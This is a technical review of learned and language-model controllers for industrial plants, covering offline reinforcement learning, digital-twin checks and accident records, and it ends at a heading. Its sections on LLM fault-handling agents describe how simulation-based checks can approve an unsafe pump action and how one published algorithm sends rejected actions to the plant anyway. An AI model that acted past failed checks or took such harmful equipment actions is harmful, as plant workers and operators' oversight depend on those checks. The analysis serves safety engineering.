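Zhan and colleagues train the policy to respect temperature limits through its reward. For each sensor, they subtract a multiple of

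ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature of the air supplied to the servers and ρ is the safety threshold. The expression equals 0.13 when the air is two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 two degrees above it. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 20% saves almost half its power. The policy therefore gains by letting the air warm up, and how close it goes to the threshold depends on the weights that the engineers give to energy and temperature. The Trane controller's pessimistic test works differently, because no energy saving can make up for a predicted breach.

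Field trials like this are still a minority. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 used only simulation, while five reached physical hardware or a production site. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate. The paper also cites a review in which machine-learning methods saved 2% to 89% of energy and simpler search rules saved 5% to 90%. These ranges are too wide to show which approach is better. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a common benchmark for reinforcement learning and language-model agents on liquid cooling, which should make comparisons easier, but it is also a simulation.

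Evidence from other buildings gives no clear reason to prefer reinforcement learning. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods on home heating and cooling, and model predictive control performed better once the results were adjusted for comfort. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on field trials and called for better experimental protocols.

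Data centres may also be getting harder to cool predictably. Luo and colleagues described the cooling demand in a Google data centre as relatively stable compared with that of a commercial building. But Ullah and colleagues point out that training large AI models makes many processors raise and lower their power together, in swings that a facility's own models don't represent. The air and water absorb swings of a few seconds, but a training run that stops or restarts can change the heat load for hours. Operators could test a learned controller by moving a large job out of one room without warning and then back. They would need to record whether disagreement among the controller's models rose before the temperature did, and whether the old controller took over in time.

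## Controllers learned from plant records

Starting up a reactor, or switching it from one grade of product to another, is harder to automate than steady running, and much of what the plant makes before it settles may be waste. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) explain in *HOFLON* that plants have long left these changes to a few expert operators, many of whom are now retiring. Model predictive control (MPC) can automate these changes where engineers have an accurate model of the process, and polyethylene plants that use it report transitions 25% to 50% faster. Where no such model exists, the obvious alternative is to train a controller on the plant's records of earlier start-ups and grade changes.

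Offline reinforcement learning can train a policy on the plant's log without putting the plant at risk, but the log contains no results for actions that nobody took.

### Why the chosen action looks too good

Most methods begin by fitting a value function, Q(s, a), also called a critic. It estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the policy then favours actions with high estimates. If the records contain similar actions, the estimate is based on what happened after them, but otherwise it is a guess.

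Suppose a plant's records cover feed flows from 40 to 60, and within that range the value of a flow equals the flow. A straight line fits these records perfectly and predicts a value of 90 at a flow of 90. But the reactor can't process that much feed, so the actual value is only 15. The policy picks 90 because that flow has the highest estimated value.

The policy can choose an overvalued action even when the critic's estimates are right on average. Suppose five untried actions are each worth 50, and the critic values them at 41, 47, 50, 53 and 59. The policy takes the last one, whose estimate is nine too high. A policy that learned by trial would receive 50 and correct the estimate, but an offline policy gets no correction until it is running the plant.

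Training can also carry the error back to earlier decisions. A common method adjusts each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the maximum runs over every possible next action a′, recorded or not. With γ = 0.9, an overestimate of 75 at one step becomes 67.5 one step earlier and about 61 the step before that. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, point out that the usual ways of stabilising reinforcement learning, including vast amounts of training data, reduce this error only slightly.

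One remedy, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimates for actions that are missing from the records. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*, Park, Shim and Lee report that conservative Q-learning controlled several simulated processes better than MPC that used a model fitted to the same data.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does not estimate the value of unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions by giving more weight to results above its estimate than to those below. If two recorded actions in the same state had values of 40 and 60, a plain average would be 50, while putting nine times as much weight on results above the estimate gives 58. IQL then trains the policy to copy recorded actions, favoring those with values above the estimate.

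### The cost of staying near the records

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the records. In the invented plant, with a penalty of 2 for every unit of flow above 60, a flow of 90 scores 90 − 2 × 30 = 30. A flow of 60 still scores 60, so the policy returns to 60 and avoids the disaster.

Suppose a diluted batch of raw material arrives and the reactor needs a flow of 75 to sustain the reaction. After the penalty, that flow scores 75 − 30 = 45, so the policy keeps the flow at 60 and the reaction dies out. The penalty is the same for dangerous and necessary actions because the records contain neither.

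Changing the size of this penalty doesn't help. If it is below 1 per unit, the score still rises with flow and the policy goes back to 90, and if it is above 1, the policy stays at 60. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance can make an intermediate flow the best choice. For example, subtracting (flow − 60)²/30 makes it 75. But the policy would also choose 75 on ordinary days, because neither the fitted line nor the penalty depends on the raw material. Nobody has checked that 75 is safe on those days.

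A plant can loosen this restriction in advance by recording a wider range of settings. Operators could run at 62 and later at 65 during a calm week, much as the controller in the Trane trials experimented with its settings. The plant loses some product in the experiment, and the results apply only to conditions like those of that week. If a disruption calls for an action far outside the records, the plant still needs an operator or a physical model that can take over.

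### Correcting a policy's actions as it runs

In July 2025 Durkin and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Shell, tested offline learning on a simulated reactor. A one-cubic-metre tank receives solvent, monomer and an initiator that starts the reaction, which turns the monomer into polymer and gives off heat. Every half-hour the controller changes the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. The reactor normally runs at about 350 K (77°C). At around 365 K the reaction can run away, driven by its own heat.

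The group set three tasks. A start-up raises the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg per cubic metre at 350 K. A "grade down" moves the reactor to 90 kg per cubic metre and 355 K, and a "grade up" brings it back. For each task, proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which are PID loops without the derivative term, ran the simulated reactor 100 times for 100 hours. The controllers had different random settings, so some were sluggish and others aggressive. These runs served as the historical records.

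The researchers trained one policy to imitate the recorded actions (behaviour cloning) and another with IQL, then added a correction to each. For the correction, they trained a neural network to predict a cost from the current state and the proposed action. The cost is the sum of the errors in polymer concentration and temperature. They built the network so that, for any state, the predicted cost is convex in the action. This means a program that adjusts the action step by step to lower the cost can't get stuck at an action that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

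The correction takes one step down the bowl:

a_new = a − η ∇c(s, a)

Here ∇c is the slope of the predicted cost and η sets the size of the step. If the predicted cost of a flow were (flow − 50)²/10 and the policy proposed 60, the slope would be 2. With η = 2, the correction would lower the flow to 56.

The scores below are averages over 100 runs. Zero is the worst recorded run on each task and 100 is the best.

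| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the imitating policy, which had copied the slow responses in the records, but barely changed IQL's averages. It helped IQL mainly in the worst start-up, where the score rose from 72.7 to 81.1.

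Durkin and colleagues conclude that offline learning can outperform traditional control, and it did outperform the average of many randomly tuned PI controllers. But no learned policy's average reached 100, the score of the best PI run. A plant that found that run's settings in its records and kept using them might do as well, unless the run scored that high because of lucky measurement noise.

The convex network predicted less accurately than an ordinary one, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47, but its corrections led to better control. The ordinary network's predictions seem to have depended mainly on the reactor's state and little on the action, so its slopes with respect to the action were small. The two networks' corrections to the coolant were often in opposite directions. The networks in the Trane trials initially had a similar fault.

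A bowl shape guarantees a lowest point, but that point may be in the wrong place. The correction has no penalty for leaving the recorded range. The method is called a safety layer, but the function it minimizes measures distance from the production targets and has no separate term for an approaching runaway. The step size also needed tuning, because large steps caused overshoot and instability. Tuning takes a few extra runs on a simulator, but on a plant each attempt would be a real grade change.

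The reward used to train IQL includes a penalty of 1,000 for a runaway. According to the paper's text, the penalty applies when the reactor temperature is below −50°C, which can't be right. The formula uses the temperature error, so the intended threshold is probably 50 degrees above target, although a runaway starts only 10 to 15 degrees above it.

### HOFLON and the distance penalty

HOFLON, which the group published in October 2025, chooses each action by optimisation while the process runs, without a separate policy network. Durkin and colleagues first train a critic on the rewards that followed each recorded action. The critic isn't trained on its own estimates for the next step, so errors in those estimates don't carry back to earlier steps.

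They also train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. For the reactor, it compresses 11 numbers describing the state and action into four. It rebuilds familiar combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error φ serves as a measure of distance from the records. At each step HOFLON picks the action with the highest value of

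Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a_previous‖²

The last term discourages sudden valve movements. For the reactor, the researchers set λ₁ to 0.08 and λ₂ to 0.04. The search took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, which is fast enough for a decision every half-hour.

They tested HOFLON on the same start-up task, again with records from 100 randomly tuned PI controllers. These are the averages over 100 test runs, with the errors converted from the paper's scaled units:

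| Controller | Polymer error (kg/m³) | Temperature error (K) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs | 22.2 | 2.1 | 10,135 |
| IQL | 24.2 | 1.4 | 10,583 |
| HOFLON | 18.7 | 1.1 | 13,044 |

Durkin and colleagues report that HOFLON's average reward was also higher than that of the best run in the records. This is possible because the critic can combine a good start from one run with a good finish from another.

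HOFLON's lead over IQL is harder to interpret. In the July study, IQL's start-up policy came close to the best recorded run, but in the later study it hardly improved on the average run. The later study built IQL from decision trees instead of neural networks and changed the reward, the measurements and the range of PI settings, so HOFLON may have beaten an unusually weak version of IQL. Neither study ran MPC on the reactor, though both describe it as the established method for such transitions.

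The second test was a grade change on a simulated paper machine. The controller had to raise the paper's weight from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and its ash content from 7% to 17%, while keeping moisture at 9%. It could adjust the flows of pulp and clay, the steam pressure and the machine's speed. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than the PI runs and IQL but was somewhat worse on weight. The researchers attribute this trade-off to the priorities they had set, which a mill could change.

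None of these tests covered conditions outside the plant records. In both HOFLON studies, the test runs had the same operating range, spread of starting conditions and measurement noise as the training data. The July study also tested its controllers on the tasks they had trained on, and the only disturbance it describes is measurement noise. The results show that a policy can combine good parts of recorded runs, which is useful for routine grade changes, but they give no evidence of how it would handle a fault.

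A loss of cooling would be a revealing test. In the reactor model, the coolant removes heat in proportion to U(T − T_c), where U measures how easily heat passes through the wall, T is the reactor's temperature and T_c is the coolant's. Suppose the reactor is at 350 K and normally needs coolant at 330 K, a difference of 20 degrees. If deposits cut U by a third, the difference must grow to 30 degrees to remove the same heat, so the coolant must fall to 320 K. If the records contain no coolant temperatures below 325 K, the distance penalty would penalize the cooling needed to prevent a runaway. The simulator is public, so anyone could make this change halfway through a run.

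The penalty may also do little to separate good actions from bad ones if a disruption makes the reactor's readings unlike any in the records, because φ could then be high for every action. HOFLON would still choose an action, because it has no fallback like the one in the Trane trials. Engineers could make a high φ trigger a handover, and the paper lists diagnostics based on φ as future work.

A November 2026 follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, examines what the autoencoder contributes and tries replacing the critic with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The first HOFLON paper had tried one on 500 of about 25,000 records, but it predicted poorly and led to worse control. The new study uses a sparse version, which can summarise a large data set with fewer points, and varies how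 heavily uncertainty is penalised. The penalty resembles the margin for disagreement among the cooling models. It should discourage the controller from acting on a bad guess at a flow of 90, but it may also discourage a necessary flow of 75.

### Learning the numbers in a written recipe

Many batch plants already run on recipes, written sequences such as "fill the tank to this level, then hold this temperature". In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the sequence fixed and let an agent choose only the numbers in it. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulator rather than offline, but fixing the sequence is another way to limit what a policy can do.

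Their simulated polymerisation reactor has a recipe with three phases and 14 parameters, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to aim for, how strongly the temperature controller reacts, and when to move to the next phase. The agent sets each phase's parameters based on the reactor's current state, and ordinary PI loops then carry out the phase. The agent makes 14 decisions in a whole batch, compared with 120 an hour for a controller that acted every 30 seconds.

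The smaller task was much easier to learn. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 agents to control the reactor directly, and only 58 of them finished all 50 test batches. Of those, only two kept process-limit violations below 5% of the recorded states, and the better one had violations in 1.54%. The three selected recipe agents broke no limits in their 50 batches and finished more than an hour faster, on average, than a fixed recipe with reasonable settings. An MPC controller with a perfect model was faster still, but no real plant has such a model. For an agent with no violations in 50 batches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of future batches with a violation is still nearly 6%.

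An operator can read the agent's 14 numbers before each phase and reject, say, a temperature target that looks too high. Engineers can also restrict each number to a range they have already approved. Limits on individual numbers don't guarantee that every combination is safe, but they are much easier to check than a neural network that moves the valves.

In a disruption, the PI loops keep correcting the temperature whatever caused it to change, but the agent can't respond until the current phase of the recipe ends. Phase one ends only when the total mass in the reactor reaches a set amount, so if the feed pump fails, the recipe could wait indefinitely. Phase two has a time limit that would end such a wait. An engineer can find and fix this kind of gap by reading the recipe, but the agent can't add the missing step.

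One of the process limits protects directly against cooling failure by capping the adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature the contents would reach if they kept reacting with no cooling. An agent that stays within this cap leaves a margin for such a failure, whatever its cause and whether or not one occurred in training.

### From simulated records to a plant

The simulated records are cleaner than a real plant's, which favours the learned controllers. Each contains 100 start-ups. A plant that starts up twice a year would need 50 years to collect as many, and would replace much of its equipment in that time. Grade changes are usually more frequent, so they are a more realistic place to begin.

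The records also contain no operator actions, although the HOFLON paper gives the retirement of operators as the reason for the work. A PI controller acts only on measurements in the log, but an operator may cut the feed because a pump sounds wrong. The log then shows a low feed followed by a poor result, and a critic could learn that low feeds cause trouble when the operator's action had limited it. HOFLON's reactor test makes the task easier still by giving the controller exact values for the initiator and for the short-lived radicals that drive the reaction. The July study withheld both, which would also be hidden in a real reactor.

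None of the simulations described here includes a stuck valve, a failed sensor or a blocked pipe. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, did change the process between training and use. They trained a policy on a model of a reactor with a volume of 7.08 cubic metres, then continued training it on one of 6.90 cubic metres. The policy adapted, but the volume had changed by only 2.5%. The researchers list learning from historical data alone as an unsolved problem.

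Parts of the approach have been tested on real equipment. The data-centre cooling trial by Zhan and colleagues is still the best evidence that offline learning can work outside a simulator. Elmaz and co-authors checked a learned procedure for replacing one solvent with another on a pilot plant at the drug company Johnson & Johnson. The agent lowered the cost by 24.9% by merging two steps that chemists normally keep separate. But it was trained in a digital twin, a simulation of the particular process, and the pilot run confirmed a planned procedure without testing how the agent would respond to a fault.

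The closest chemical example is a controller for the temperatures in an industrial distillation column. According to the survey by Bloor and colleagues, the controller's developers trained it on historical operating data, including the step-like adjustments typical of manual control, and then fine-tuned it online. The survey describes this as preparation for real-world deployment but does not report hours of operation or operator takeovers.

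Bloor and colleagues also want more work on off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. It could weed out bad policies with little effort, but it has the same blind spot as the critic. Durkin and colleagues propose following such checks with silent running. Engineers would then have to decide how large a difference between the controller's proposal and the operator's action counts as a warning, and the researchers say nobody has yet found a reliable threshold.

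## Language-model agents that respond to equipment faults

A controller trained on a plant's records has not learned how to respond to faults that are missing from those records. Conventional fault-tolerant control has a similar gap, because engineers program its responses for the faults they expect. Some researchers propose filling this gap with a large language model, whose training text includes general information about pumps, valves and reactors. Given a plant's drawings and current readings, the model might work out a sensible response that nobody had programmed.

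Much of this work comes from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg and from Mehmet Mercangöz's group at Imperial College London, which also developed HOFLON. The automation company ABB helps fund the Imperial group. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (May 2025), Gill, Vyas and colleagues set out to handle unknown types of fault, but they tested only one familiar fault, in a simulation.

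### A clogged pipe, from symptom to action

The simulated plant has four tanks, and a central pump moves liquid from three of them in turn into the fourth. The simulation can also produce leaks and a worn pump, but the team tested only a clogged pipe. The expected response was to raise the pump's power. The system works as follows:

1. A monitoring agent compares the sensor readings with normal behaviour and flags a symptom, such as a low flow.
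2. An action agent, which is a language model, reads a description of the plant and its current state. It proposes valve positions and a pump power.
3. A digital twin simulates the proposal.
4. A validation script checks the proposal and its simulated result against fixed rules. If they pass, the settings go to the plant.
5. If they fail, a reprompting agent, also a language model, receives the reasons and suggests an improved action, which the twin simulates in turn.

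For example, the action agent might open the right valve but leave the pump at its usual power. The script would reject this, and the reprompting agent could then suggest increasing the pump's power.

Gill and colleagues compared two OpenAI models and three ways of describing the plant. Each run had 15 expected actions.

| Plant description | GPT-4o: correct actions | GPT-4o: retries | GPT-4o-mini: correct actions | GPT-4o-mini: retries |
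|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Diagrams of the plant and its operating states | 14 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Simulation code | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

There was only one fault, so these scores don't measure the share of faults resolved. They also overstate how well the models handled the fault, because the 15 actions include routine valve movements. All 11 missed actions across the six runs were pump actions, and the pump was the part that needed an unusual setting. Gill and colleagues don't report how long the decisions took.

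The paper's description of the system also conflicts with its published algorithm in two places. According to the description, the model had to detect the clog from sensor values, but the algorithm gives it the type of fault. The description also includes a safety system that takes over when the retries run out, whereas the algorithm sends the rejected action to the plant anyway. This is harmless in a simulation, but in a real plant it would remove the safeguard after the model had failed several times in a row.

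### More faults and repeated runs

The same groups published a larger test in June 2026. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, ran each model ten times on each fault. They added a planning agent, which chooses the operating state to aim for before the action agent chooses the settings. They also added a second simulated plant, a stirred-tank reactor in which the agent changes only the targets of three PID loops. These are the successful runs out of ten:

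| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: worn pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened outlet pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1-mini therefore handled 78 of 80 faults and GPT-4o-mini 64. (The paper credits GPT-4o-mini with 51 successes in 60 runs on the tanks, but its five faults add up to 41 in 50. The other ten were probably runs without a fault.)

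GPT-4o-mini made some potentially harmful choices. When the main pump was worn, the model turned on all the required equipment but often turned on the worn pump too. When a sensor failed, the model sometimes switched to the bypass pump although the main route was still usable. When the cooling valve was stuck, none of the runs that needed a retry succeeded. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback corrects passing errors but can't correct a model's failure to locate the fault.

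These tests also left out diagnosis, which may be the hardest part of handling an unforeseen fault, because monitoring software identified the fault before either model began to plan. The researchers also decided in advance which responses were correct, and their answer for a clogged pipe changed. In 2025 they expected more pump power. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the clogged line in the same set of tanks as unusable and requires the bypass pump. More power may clear a mild clog but make a severe one dangerous, so the best response depends on details, such as severity, that the fault's name doesn't include.

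### When the twin assumes a clear pipe

The simulation is the main safeguard in this design, but it may not include an unforeseen fault. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled. In the 2025 test, the simulations shared a configuration file that contained the fault settings, so the twin apparently included the clog.

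Suppose a centrifugal pump normally sends 10 cubic metres an hour at 2.5 bar through a pipe with a limit of 6 bar. Deposits then partly block the pipe, so the flow falls to 6.3 cubic metres an hour and the pressure between the pump and the blockage rises to 4.0 bar. The action agent proposes running the pump 30% faster to restore the flow.

If the pipe's resistance stays the same, pressure rises with the square of pump speed, so a 30% increase in speed multiplies pressure by 1.3², or 1.69. The twin models a clear pipe, so it predicts 2.5 × 1.69 = 4.2 bar, and the check approves the action. The real pressure reaches 4.0 × 1.69 = 6.8 bar, which is over the limit. Because the check didn't reject the action, it doesn't trigger a retry.

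The sensor readings already differed from the digital twin's predictions before the pump sped up. Engineers can therefore have the software estimate the fault from live data before it simulates any action. The pipe's resistance is roughly the pressure divided by the square of the flow. It was 2.5/10² = 0.025 when the pipe was clear and is now 4.0/6.3² = 0.10, four times as high. With the new figure, the twin predicts 6.8 bar at the higher speed, so the check rejects that speed. The agent can then try the bypass pump.

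This works only if the twin can represent the fault that occurred. If liquid leaks out just before the flow meter, the measured flow drops while the pressure at the pump hardly changes. If only the resistance can vary in the twin, it can match these readings only as a blockage. A higher pump speed could then pass the twin's check, even though it would push more liquid out through the leak.

Another protection is to act in small, reversible steps. If the pump runs only 5% faster, the twin of the clear pipe predicts a rise of 0.26 bar, but the real rise is 0.41 bar. The pressure is still only 4.4 bar, so the software can stop and slow the pump again. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends comparing predicted and actual behaviour in this way for actions that take effect slowly. The comparison doesn't help with an action that can't be undone, such as adding a chemical to a reactor.

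Engineers can also simulate each proposal over a range of conditions. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a physical laboratory line that moves a continuous sheet of material over rollers. Their language model tunes a conventional controller, which runs the motors. A simulation must show that each change keeps the motors within their limits, improves performance, and keeps the worst error acceptable across a range of machine parameters.

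Li and colleagues report that the system cut errors in the sheet's tension by 55.7% and in its speed by 82.4%, and that it outperformed a model predictive controller. Their machine differed from the simulation, so this is better evidence than a test in which the two match. But allowing for a range of conditions protects only against faults within that range. For example, a hypothetical digital twin that allowed for resistance 20% above or below normal would not cover a pipe with four times the normal resistance.

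An independent interlock works without the digital twin. A pressure trip with its own sensor would stop the pump at 6 bar, whatever the simulation had predicted. The plant would lose production, but the pipe would stay intact.

### Rules, simulations and a second model as judge

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several ways of checking proposals. The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has 22 alarms, five sets of main and standby pumps, and 11 independent safety functions that the agents can't bypass. The researchers ran 20 scenarios, each with one fault or several at once.

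Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at a total cost of $399,000 under the study's assumed prices. With checked agents based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, stops fell to between five and eight, and the cost fell by $209,000 to $265,000. In four scenarios, the column's condenser, which turns vapour back into liquid, lost cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could prevent a stop. If those four scenarios would have ended in a stop whatever the agents did, the agents prevented 10 to 13 of the other 14 stops.

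The type of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. In 20 scenarios, it had 13 stops with no check, 15 when another language model judged its proposals, and 7 with fixed rules. The rules check whether the evidence supports an action, whether the agent has the authority to take it, and whether the operating procedures and limits allow it. A judge can do damage by rejecting a useful action as well as by approving a bad one. The two extra stops with the language-model judge could be chance, but the result gives no reason to trust a language model as the only judge.

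Fixed rules may also forbid the right response to an unusual fault. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version of such rules on simulated room heating. A checker works out the action that an expert's rules prescribe and rejects anything else. If the model runs out of retries, the system uses the prescribed action. The trained model agreed with the rules in 91.5% of decisions. But this system can't improve on the rules, and if a fault made them wrong, the checker would reject the correct action. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues advises against using a language model where a set of rules already covers the problem.

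The OperAItor results don't show how well simulation works as a check on unforeseen faults, because its twin matched the simulated plant exactly. A simple extension would be to run the same 20 scenarios with one fault missing from the twin each time. Comparing the number of stops with the number under the fixed rules would show how much the twin's protection depends on already including the fault.

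### Two heaters and a harmful proposal

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a test in which a language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters. The model had to keep their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. On a digital twin, the errors were 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for the PID controller.

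In one published example, the model proposed 0.25 watts for each of two heaters, although one was already hotter and would have overheated. The system checked whether a proposal would move the average temperature towards the target and whether each heater's power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. This proposal was within the power limits and could also have passed the temperature check, because a cool heater can bring down the average while the other overheats. A separate temperature limit for each heater would close this gap, but someone has to anticipate the problem to add one.

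The model also predicted temperatures poorly by itself. In one comparison, its error grew from 0.1 degrees after three seconds to 3.3 degrees after thirty. This is a good reason to use a simulator for the predictions, even an imperfect one.

### Thirty seconds to decide

On the physical heaters, each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds, compared with an average of 12 seconds on the digital twin. Vyas and Mercangöz explain that the physical heaters kept running while the model worked, so the readings no longer matched the expected values, which led to more retries and longer delays. The simulated heaters paused until the model responded.

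Later systems are not much faster when they include a simulation. In *From Detection to Action*, a single call to the model took two to four seconds, but average run times for each fault ranged from 31 to 54 seconds. Retrieving plant information, simulating proposals and retrying took up much of the remaining time. The small model used by Wang and colleagues ran on local hardware and averaged 3.84 seconds with a much simpler check.

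Whether this is fast enough depends on the fault. Deposits can build up in a heat exchanger over weeks, so a minute's delay makes no difference. If a vessel holding five cubic metres drains at 60 cubic metres an hour after its feed pump fails, it is empty in five minutes. An agent that takes 50 seconds uses a sixth of that time before the standby pump starts. In the polymerisation reactor from the offline-learning studies, a runaway can start 10 to 15 degrees above the normal temperature. The agent has time to act if the temperature rises by one degree a minute, but at one degree a second the reaction may be out of control before the agent answers.

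Slow decisions can also make a feedback loop unstable. Suppose a tank's level is 10 cm too high, and a model takes 34 seconds to turn each reading into a new flow rate. The model sets the flow rate to remove the whole error over the next 34 seconds.

- After 34 seconds the level is still 10 cm too high, because the first correction is only starting. The model takes a second reading of 10 cm.
- After 68 seconds the first correction has worked and the level is right. But the correction for the second reading now begins.
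- After 102 seconds the level is 10 cm too low.

The level then keeps swinging between 10 cm too high and 10 cm too low. If the model corrects only a quarter of the error each time, the swings disappear, but halving the error takes 102 seconds. A PID loop that acts every second can correct the level much sooner. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice where response time is critical.

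A language model can still choose the settings for a fast loop. In the simulated reactor with the fouled cooling surface, the cooling valve was already fully open and the temperature kept rising. The agent lowered the inlet flow target, and the PID loops carried out the change. This reduced the heat from the reaction. The reactor made less product but kept running.

Language models can also tune control loops. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), remotely hosted models found acceptable PID settings for 75% to 89% of 100 simulated processes with simple dynamics and 77% to 79% of 100 more complex ones. According to the paper, the tests don't show readiness for a real plant, and every setting should still be checked with calculations and simulations.

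## Accident records and safety rules for learned controllers

Most evidence about learned controllers comes from simulations or from the companies that sell and run the systems. Accident records are a separate check, but it is hard to search them for accidents involving learned controllers. Databases of AI incidents, such as the OECD's monitor, rely largely on news reports, which seldom identify the part that failed. Official records, such as the European Union's database of major accidents at sites with dangerous substances, give more technical detail, but they predate learned controllers and don't classify accidents by whether one was involved.

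An accident counts as a failure of a learned controller only if a component trained on data made or influenced the harmful decision. An accident caused only by a robot's broken wheel or a fault in hand-written code doesn't qualify.

### The robot collision at Erith

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London. The London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) records that around 800 staff left the building and about 100 firefighters attended. The fire took more than 13 hours to bring under control, and nobody was reported injured.

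The AI Incident Database's *Incident 126* lists the fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse as harm from an alleged AI system that Ocado developed and deployed. There is little public evidence for that label. Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse* reports Ocado's statement that a collision between three robots on the grid appeared to have caused the fire. The fire brigade said in a notice the following day that the cause was still under investigation.

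Neither account identifies a failed component. A wheel could have seized, a radio message could have gone missing, or the traffic program could have sent two robots to the same square. Only the last would be a control error, and it would count as a failure of a learned controller only if the program had learned its routes rather than followed written rules. Erith should therefore be recorded as a robot accident of unknown cause.

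Ocado had already lost its Andover warehouse to a fire in 2019. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* attributes the fire to an electrical fault, so it doesn't count as a learned-controller accident either.

### Why an empty record would prove little

These two fires don't show whether a learned controller has ever caused a major accident at a plant. Even a complete search that found no such accident would be weak evidence of safety, because few plants use these controllers.

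Suppose 20 plants have each run a learned controller for four years, a total of 80 plant-years, and that a similar plant with conventional control has a major accident on average once in 10,000 years. If the learned controllers made accidents ten times as likely, the expected number over the 80 plant-years would be only 0.08, and there would be a 92% chance of seeing none.

Incomplete reporting weakens the evidence further. With no reported accidents in 80 plant-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% a year on each plant's accident rate. If only a quarter of such accidents would be publicly traced to the controller, the record is equivalent to 20 plant-years with full reporting, and the limit rises to 15%.

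A company may have little reason to publish its software's role in an accident, and an investigator may conclude only that a valve was in the wrong position. To find out whether the software put it there, the investigator would need the version of the policy that was running, its inputs and its outputs. If the plant retrains the policy every day and doesn't keep old versions, nobody can reconstruct the decision afterwards.

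### A falling level in an overfilling tower

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people. The accident is a good test case for learned controllers, although it didn't involve one, because the main level reading was wrong but looked normal.

Workers were restarting a distillation tower 52 metres tall after a month of maintenance. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board, liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours while the outlet valve stayed closed. The level transmitter covered only a span of 1.5 metres near the bottom. Its readings fell as the tower filled:

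| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dawn | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled out of the top of the tower. The relief valves opened and sent it to a drum too small to hold it. Liquid then shot out of the drum's stack, and the vapour ignited at 13:20.

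The transmitter calculated the level from the buoyant force on a part immersed in the liquid. Once the liquid covered that part completely, adding more didn't change the reading, but heating the liquid lowered it, because hot liquid is less dense and pushes up less. If the density falls by a fifth, a reading of 100% drops to about 80%. The CSB found that the instrument's calibration didn't match the liquid's density at operating temperature.

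### How a learned controller might have responded

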